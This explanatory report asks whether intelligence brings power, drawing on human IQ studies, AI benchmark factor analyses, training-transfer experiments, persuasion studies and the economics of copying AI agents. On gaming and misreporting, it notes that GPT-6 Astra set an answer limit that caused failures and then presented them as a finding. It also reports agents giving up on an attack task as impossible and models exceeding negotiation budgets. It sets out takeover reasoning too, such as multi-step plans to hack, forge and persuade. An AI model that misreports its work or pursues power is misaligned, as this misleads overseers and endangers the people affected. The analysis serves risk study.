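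The correlations do not prove that they have a single cause in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. Another theory is that abilities strengthen one another during childhood, as when a child with a good memory learns words faster and then understands more of what she reads.

Despite these correlations, training people in one demanding activity does little to make them better at very different ones, according to the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who have combined the results of many experiments. Their *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017) reports that practice at holding information in mind improved children's scores by 0.46 standard deviations on similar memory tasks, but by only 0.12 on other kinds of task. Their later analysis of music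 lessons (2020) pooled 54 studies with nearly 7,000 children. The lessons seemed to raise other abilities by about 0.2 standard deviations in studies that did not assign children to them at random and gave the comparison group no alternative activity, but the effect was close to zero in better-designed studies.

The two findings are compatible because the correlations compare different people, while the training studies measure changes in the same person. In Spearman's equation, vocabulary lessons raise s for the vocabulary test but not g, so the score for rotating shapes stays the same. Strong chess players tend to be more intelligent than average, probably because intelligent people do better at chess and are more likely to keep playing.

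School may be an exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) and concluded that an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by 1 to 5 points, on a scale where 15 points is one standard deviation. But schools teach many subjects for years, and earlier work by Ritchie suggested that the gains are in particular skills rather than in general intelligence.

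A high score in one field is a good sign of ability in others if it reflects general ability, but not if it reflects practice. An employer who hires a champion programmer to run a sales team is assuming that the programmer's success came from general ability.

### From intelligence to job performance

For many years, the standard estimate of how much intelligence helps at work came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). It put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. The figure came from an earlier study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, where the correlation ranged from 0.23 in unskilled work to 0.58 in professional and managerial work.

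Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.51 includes a large upward correction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, nobody can see how badly the others would have done, so the correlation among its employees is too low. Paul Sackett and three colleagues objected in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that most of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, whom employers had usually not chosen by such a test. They concluded that the correction was too large, and estimated 0.31 instead. Some psychologists reply that employers also choose staff by education and interviews, which are related to intelligence, so Sackett's correction is too small. But studies from this century alone point to an even lower figure, about 0.22.

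If test scores and job performance are both normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen employees in the same job will be the better worker 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.51, and 60% of the time when it is 0.31. Intelligence is thus versatile in that it helps in almost every job, but in most jobs the advantage is modest.

### From intelligence to income and office

Sweden, Finland and Norway tested nearly all young men for military service, which lets researchers compare a man's cognitive score at about 18 with his later income and position. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) makes this comparison for 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned slightly less.

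The plateau does not appear in Finland or Norway. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with data on 336,000 Finnish men. His results closely matched the Swedish ones for the bottom 90% of earners, but above that, ability rose faster and faster with pay. He could not explain the difference. He and two colleagues then found the same steep rise in both countries, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

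The dispute is more about the shape of the curve than its height. In all three countries, the highest earners score on average roughly one standard deviation above ordinary men, a level that about one man in six reaches. Political and business leaders score about the same.

| Group | Average or median cognitive score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish men earning over €60,000 | 1 SD above average | Keuschnigg and colleagues |
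| Top 1% of earners, Finland and Norway | 1 SD above median earners | Marginal Revolution |
| Swedish mayors | 0.68 SD above average | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish members of parliament | 0.84 SD above average | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Chief executives of large Swedish companies | Top 17% of men | Adams and colleagues |

The figures for politicians come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which used records of more than 200,000 candidates and test scores for the men born between 1951 and 1980. Scores rose with rank, from unsuccessful candidates through local councillors and mayors to members of parliament. Elected politicians also scored higher than their brothers, and that gap was 70% as large as the gap between them and the population, so a privileged family does not explain most of their advantage. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political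 Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues) also found that elected Finnish politicians scored above unsuccessful candidates, who scored above the population.

But intelligence is not the main difference between people in power and other successful people. In Sweden, doctors and academic social scientists scored higher on cognitive tests than members of parliament, but the academics scored lower on leadership, which army psychologists judged from an interview about traits such as emotional stability and social maturity.

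Chief executives show a similar pattern. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The interview score predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive score did, and being tall also helped a little. For every head of a large company, more than 100 men in managerial jobs had a better combination of these three traits than the median head but did not get such a post during the seven years of the study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive.

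How much people earn from their intelligence also depends on what others will pay for. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) found that in Finland the labour-market value of cognitive skills fell between 2001 and 2015, while the value of being outgoing rose. *Since You're So Rich, You Must* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that finance workers' pay rose enormously without any improvement in their measured talent. Someone who entered banking at the right time earned far more than an equally clever person who became a teacher.

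### Whether the human evidence applies to machines

These results are weak grounds for concluding that even a very intelligent machine would gain only a modest advantage, mainly because human intelligence varies over a narrow range compared with the differences that people who worry about superintelligence have in mind. If every car in a city had a top speed between 150 and 160 km/h, a researcher would correctly find that top speed hardly affects who gets to work first, but that finding would not show how much sooner someone in a helicopter would arrive.

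The Swedish tests do not even cover the whole human range in detail. The highest score goes to the top 4% of men, so someone who is one in a hundred thousand gets the same score as someone who is one in thirty. Studies that do separate people at the top find that differences there still matter. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) describes an American project that gave university entrance tests to gifted children of about 13 and followed them for decades. Even within the top 1%, those in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest quarter. Terviö notes that in Finland about 7% of men with the best score on a visual pattern test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

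This evidence supports the view that more intelligence keeps bringing more success, at least in invention. It does not show the same for gaining power over others, and it covers only humans, who all have one body and a working day of similar length. If the relationship stayed linear, a correlation of 0.31 would imply that someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would perform 3.1 standard deviations above average. No such person has ever lived, so nobody can check whether the relationship flattens or steepens at that level. The general factor also may not apply to AI systems, because it describes how people differ from one another, and an AI system's abilities may not go together in the same way.

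Selection also hides some of what intelligence can do. Suppose a party picks candidates who are either very clever or very charming. The clever candidates will tend to be less charming, so cleverness will seem to do little for their careers, even though it got many of them selected. People also choose whether to compete. Samuli Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the smartest people may not want to be chief executives because of the pressure and uncertainty. Data on who holds office therefore understate how many clever people could have gained it if they had tried, and a machine that pursued power would not share their reluctance.

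There is also a bias in the other direction. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, found that most of the effect of early ability on earnings comes through education. Some of that is because people learn useful things, but some is because universities admit people by examination and employers prefer people with degrees. To that extent, intelligence pays because institutions have decided to reward it, and they could decide not to reward it in a machine.

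The economist Garett Jones suggests in *Hive Mind* (2015) that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. One extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for an individual, but one extra point in a country's average is associated with about 6% higher income per person. Jones thinks that people with higher scores save more, cooperate more and choose better policies, which benefits everyone around them. If he is right, studies of individuals miss most of what intelligence produces and would be a poor guide to what many capable AI systems could do together.

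The comparison between countries is weak evidence for this, because many of the national averages came from small, unrepresentative samples, especially in poor countries, and wealth itself raises test scores through better health and schooling. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by test score and had them play a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation. When players could expect to meet the same partner for many rounds, the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation in the low-scoring groups declined.

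These gains came from cooperation inside the group, not from power over anyone outside it. A group that works well together will often become richer and can use that wealth to influence outsiders. But its members also need to want the same thing, and in the experiment both players gained from cooperating.

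## How far AI capability transfers between fields

An AI model may be good at both law and chemistry because learning one subject made it better at the other, which is called transfer, or because its developer trained it on both. Only transfer would make it good at something nobody trained it to do. This matters for gaining power because some ways of doing so, such as a palace coup or a secret negotiation, leave few records for a model to learn from.

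### Whether general intelligence is possible

David Wolpert proved the "no free lunch" theorems in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. They show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem, which seems at first to rule out general intelligence. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If both continuations are weighted equally, a program that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that always breaks it.

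However, almost all the problems in this average have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. Real-world patterns often continue, so methods that look for them do better than those that don't. The theorems also apply to human brains, so they cannot show that machines must be less general than people.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in public with another leading AI researcher about whether general intelligence exists. Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?* quotes a webcast in which LeCun called human generality an illusion. He thinks people seem general to themselves because they cannot conceive of the problems they cannot solve. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort the possible signals from one eye into two classes, and a brain could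 learn only a minute fraction of them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. But a month later he called the AI of the day "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun answered that they mostly disagreed about words.

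LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it has little to do with power. Gaining power over people takes skills such as arguing, planning and organising, and a single human brain can learn all of them. His other reply to Hassabis is more relevant. He argues that a system that could in principle learn anything may learn most things too slowly to be useful.

The AI researcher François Chollet made efficiency the basis of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. In a much simplified form,

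intelligence ≈ (skill gained × novelty of the tasks) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Two people who pass the same Portuguese exam have equal skill. If one needed three months and the other three years, the first learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Spanish.

Chollet's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model can evidently learn unfamiliar games quickly, though MindStudio, a software company, reports that the foundation does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence. The test also counts only the moves made within a game, whereas Chollet's definition includes all earlier experience,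 and Astra's training used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Whether one factor explains benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI, like the one psychologists find in people. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. They rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 across models, which gives six benchmarks a total variance of 6. Then they look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies the most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

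*AGC-Bench* (2026) analyzed the scores of 83 models in six creative fields, such as storytelling. The best single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 81.5% of their total variance (4.89 out of 6). A correlation of 0.78 between every pair of fields would give about the same result. In random data of the same size, the equivalent of the 4.89 stayed below 1.53 in 95% of trials, so chance does not explain the result.

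Studies of other benchmarks also find that one factor explains most of the variance in models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the share at 65.6%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, found 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, compared with the 40–60% typical of people, but it had complete data for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

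These percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies use different methods. Some use principal components, which count all the variance in the scores, including noise specific to one benchmark. Others use factor analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that this method attributes to the factors only the variance that benchmarks share.

A large first factor is also compatible with separate abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three factors that were larger than chance would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

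Moreover, the first factor may reflect the size of the models rather than transfer. AI companies with more money can train larger models on more text about every subject, which could raise scores in every field even if learning one field did not help with another. If scores in law and chemistry each correlated at 0.9 with spending on training, and nothing else connected them, they would correlate at 0.81 with each other.

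Some evidence supports this explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews a 29-model analysis that found three factors, the largest of which had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Mixing old and new models in one sample has a similar effect, because newer models have usually had more training in everything. Models also learn from much of the same internet text, so they tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

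Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* assumes a single ability from the start. Epoch, a research group, uses the index to combine many benchmarks into one scale, even though few models have taken all of them. Roughly, it gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50% on it, and a model with a capability of 170 should score 73%. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high capability estimate even if it was never tested on easy ones.

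A single C is a good summary if models that are strong in one field are strong in the others, but it can rank two models in the wrong order for a particular job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 using a separate version of the index for each field. Astra led overall, 166 to 164, and scored 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

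### Training a model on one field

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model on one field and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a medium-sized model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone by two methods. In *imitation* (supervised fine-tuning), the model learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

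| Field tested | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved the model in every field in the table, though only slightly in medicine and following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference between the methods in more than 20 reasoning models from other developers.

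One measure of transfer divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning the result is about 80%, but it falls to about 15% without the planning test. That test consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so guessing should score well above the untrained model's 10.7%. The model probably failed to give its answers in the required form, and any training that fixed this would look like a large gain in planning ability.

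Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because it changes the model less. On mathematics and other reasoning tasks, imitation shifted the model's internal activity about twice as much as reinforcement learning did. But on tasks such as conversation and following instructions, where the results differed most, the shifts were nearly equal (38.2 and 36.9 on their measure). The model's choice of words fits their explanation better, because imitation changed it more on both kinds of task.

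Other experiments with reinforcement learning found less transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved results on math problems at all levels but barely helped with programming or science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the extent of transfer as actively debated.

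How far AI capability transfers depends partly on the field it is transferred to. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six fields. Training on other fields considerably improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but performance in logic, simulation and reading tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a smaller model. Training on any of four fields raised its mathematics score, but it mostly needed direct training to improve in logic and puzzles.

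The 2025 study suggests that models learn a lot of mathematics, programming and science from their pretraining text, and that reinforcement learning in any field helps them use it. If so, some of the apparent transfer from logic to mathematics is the recovery of mathematics that the model had already learned. A field that is rare in the pretraining text would benefit less. This makes an AI system less likely to pick up political intrigue as a by-product of learning to solve equations, although the pretraining text also includes a great deal of history, so a model may already have learned more about intrigue than its mathematics scores would suggest.

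### The leading models in late 2026

Protein design used to need specialised AI models. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached, with at least one success for each target, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, the rate was 19%.

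The general model relied on specialised models to supply the amino acid sequences and choose which designs to test. It did more of the work in a second round, in which it rewrote parts of existing antibodies, and 66% to 70% of those versions attached. An unreleased OpenAI model also beat RFdiffusion on a computer-scored design test, by 43.7% to 27.8%, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A general model has thus come close to a specialist in a field far from conversation. This is strong evidence of versatility but weaker evidence of transfer, since the models may have learned a good deal about proteins in training.

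Ordinary office work has been harder. Epoch gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would get. The best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

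Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Fable 5.2, which had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of the index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

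### Persuasion, negotiation and business

AI is tested less in the fields most closely tied to power than in mathematics or programming. For example, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable. They included law, finance and cybersecurity but deliberately left out government.

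Persuasion is the best-studied field. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued for a candidate. In the United States, a conversation moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These effects are large compared with that of ordinary campaign contact in a general election, which is roughly zero. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and talk about politics, whereas most voters can refuse to talk to a campaign.

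For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27%. Both effects were larger than that of making the model bigger. So a model's general ability helps it persuade people, but a developer who wants a persuasive model gains more by training it for persuasion.

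More capable models generally got better prices when Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had models bargain over consumer goods in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). Some models also went over budget or accepted unreasonable deals. In 2022, Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program built for the game, so its success shows what a specialised system could do.

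Models have improved at running a business, at least in simulation. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts. By February 2026, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine business in a test by Andon Labs. The models of late 2026 may do much better, but simulated customers are probably easier to deal with than real ones.

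### Whether the gaps close

Models have improved quickly in some of their weak fields. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his work to AI, and it failed every task. By October, a model could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from its test and now partly automates it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

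Models were still far behind top human players at the hardest difficulty, where GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games and top players win an estimated 85%. In the game's sequel, which came out in 2026 and which models know less about, Astra won 35% of games at the hardest difficulty and top players win about 95%.

Benchmark scores capped at 100% can make gaps between fields appear to close when they have not. Suppose a model's scores rise from 60% in law and 90% in mathematics to 95% and 99%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 4, but the mathematics score could rise by at most 10 points. Astra has reached 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so that test can no longer measure how far its mathematics is ahead of its other abilities. On the Epoch index, which has no upper limit, its mathematics score was 6 points higher than its software engineering score. Kan and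 colleagues found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led their benchmark overall but was still weak in software engineering.

Some of the unevenness may last because of how companies train models. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program in seconds, so a company can reward a model for millions of correct attempts. Judging whether an experiment was worth doing takes an expert much longer. Persuasion in a short conversation is fairly easy to score by asking people their opinion before and after. Winning an election takes months, and no two elections are alike, so a model cannot practise it in the same way.

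A model could surpass people without being equally good at everything. It could be far better than them at mathematics and slightly better at negotiation, for example. But uneven ability matters when a plan depends on several skills. Suppose a plan requires a model to break into a computer system (with a 99% chance of success), forge a document (99%) and win over an official (50%). The whole plan then has only a 49% chance of working, unless the model can find someone else to persuade the official.

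## Copying AI systems and giving them new tasks

A company that has trained an AI model to do advanced mathematics can run thousands of copies of it the same day, while a university cannot copy a mathematician it has trained. The company can also move a copy from mathematics to contract law within seconds by changing its instructions. If it trains the model in a new skill, every copy it starts afterwards has that skill. Human experts cannot switch fields or share new skills this way, so AI labour could be more fungible than human talent even if AI ability is uneven across fields.

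### What a copy needs

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes. Anyone with the file can copy it in about seven minutes over a fast office connection (10 gigabits a second). Training the model cost far more than copying it does, but the developer paid for that only once.

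The file does nothing until chips run it. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve hundreds of users from a single set of weights, so a "copy" is usually just one running session, with its own instructions and its own record of the work so far. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips have to read all the weights, but one reading can serve every session on the rack. By Epoch AI's estimate, the time in milliseconds that a rack needs to write 1,000 tokens for each of B sessions is the larger of two quantities:

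t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B).

A rack's speed depends on how long it takes to move data and how long it takes to do the arithmetic. One session takes about 870 milliseconds. With 869 sessions it takes about 1,300, so the rack does 869 times as much work in one and a half times as long. Up to that point, extra copies add little time because the chips aren't fully busy. Beyond it, doubling the number of sessions doubles the time. Real racks are slower than this, and long tasks fill them sooner. If each session has to read 25,000 tokens rather than 8,000, the limit comes at 130 sessions.

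Someone also has to tell the copies what to do. When Anthropic tested whether its general model Claude could design proteins that attach to a chosen target, it wrote a prompt of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. It also gave the model existing open-source design programs and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that costs up to $37,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the designs worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic did not have to train a new model, and it can reuse the prompt with any number of copies.

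How useful a copy is can depend on the tools it has. In another case that Anthropic describes, scientists asked several AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) to collect genetic sequences from a database of viruses. Even the strongest agent made too many mistakes for reliable research. Once the scientists added a program that fetches the records in a fixed way, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Somebody had to build that program, but every later agent can use it.

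Further training is usually the slowest way to give a model a new task. Training on a passage takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, and the developer also needs good examples or a reliable way to grade answers. Training can also damage other skills, as imitation training on mathematics did in an experiment by Huan and colleagues. But the developer can keep the old weights and run both versions, whereas a person who retrains for a new job cannot leave a copy in the old one.

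Copies of an AI system do not automatically share what they learn. A copy's weights stay the same while it works, so a discovery remains in that session unless the copy writes it down for others to read or the developer trains the model on it.

### Moving half a budget from coding to biology

Some software engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on AI. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or $60 per million tokens. At that price, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour and costs $7.56 an hour.

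Suppose a company has $2 million a year for programming and moves half of it to biology. The table compares agents at that price with human specialists who cost $100 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year. In this example, a programmer needs four years to retrain as a biologist, and the company pays full salaries during the retraining.

| | Human specialists | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours that $2 million buys | 20,000 | 265,000 |
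| Programming hours in the first year after the move | 10,000 | 132,000 |
| Biology hours in the first year after the move | None | 132,000 |
| Cost of the switch | $4 million in salaries | New instructions and tools, perhaps further training |

The company could hire biologists instead of retraining programmers, but that takes months and depends on finding biologists who want the job. Retraining the programmers could waste much of their skill. Gathmann and Schönberg found that German graduates would earn 30% less after moving to a distant occupation.

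When the company moves half of its agents' computing power from programming to protein work, their programming hours fall by half, although the model is as good at programming as before. The model's weights make the computing power useful for both jobs, but an hour of chip time spent on proteins is no longer available for software.

Epoch's tests on its own office work showed that an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of an expert's. If an agent needs ten hours to do what an expert does in one, the equivalent of an expert-hour costs about $76, and most of the agent's price advantage disappears. If it needs ten hours in programming and thirty in biology, the company still moves half its budget but gets much less work for the money.

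Computing power, like money, is easy to convert into other resources. Its owner can sell it in a large market, by the chip-hour or by the million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. An AI company can turn its chips into money by selling access to a model, or into labour by running the model for itself, but it cannot use the same chip for both at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, and the chips that run those agents are not serving customers.

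The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than its raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain much of the difference because they are better suited to running agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays real coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for the older H200.

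Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about as many as four full-time employees combined. Together, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

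### Why copies might be more fungible than talent

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson explored the consequences of copying computer simulations of particular human brains, which he called ems. An employer could train one em and make as many copies as it wanted, so Hanson expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Some copies would exist for only a few hours to finish one task. Competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware, because copying would make rare talents abundant.

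Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, applied a similar argument to companies in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025). A firm today must find good engineers and wait for them to learn how it works. Patel points out that a firm whose engineers were AI systems could copy its best one a million times, along with what that engineer had learned about the firm. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together, or run enough copies of its chief executive to look into every decision.

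Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. In his view, that many copies could be dangerous even if none was cleverer than a capable person. Li and Bye's estimate for the best models is of similar size, but it covers the whole industry's chips rather than one developer's.

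All three arguments concern the limited supply of human talent more than its versatility. A clever person may be able to learn either programming or biology, but she can do only one at a time, and a country has a fixed number of clever people in any given year. By copying an AI system, a government or company could put nearly all its skilled labour into whichever problem mattered most that week, even if the system were somewhat worse at each job than the best human.

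### Two discoveries by many agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in DNA databases. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours in total, which is as many hours as one person works full-time in ten years. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that its scientists gave only high-level direction. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) notes that nobody yet knew what the system does.

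Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the credit. He had worked on the system for four years, often using Claude, and suspected that his team's findings had contributed to the discovery (Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). If so, the 21-hour figure omits some of the most valuable work, which was knowing where to look.

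The second case is easier to check. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay one specialist for about six months of full-time work.

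The agents read the existing research and found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Anthropic then used the same model on other encryption methods and found better attacks on weakened versions of several of them.

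### Shared errors and the cost of working together

A thousand copies of one model are less useful than a thousand different experts in one important respect, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n advisers each estimate something, and their errors have a correlation of r with one another. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

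independent advisers. With 950 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about ten.

Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. In the first runs, the agents kept concluding that the task was impossible and hardly tried. More copies would probably have given up too. A researcher then told the model about this tendency and got it to reorganise the search. After further prompting, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

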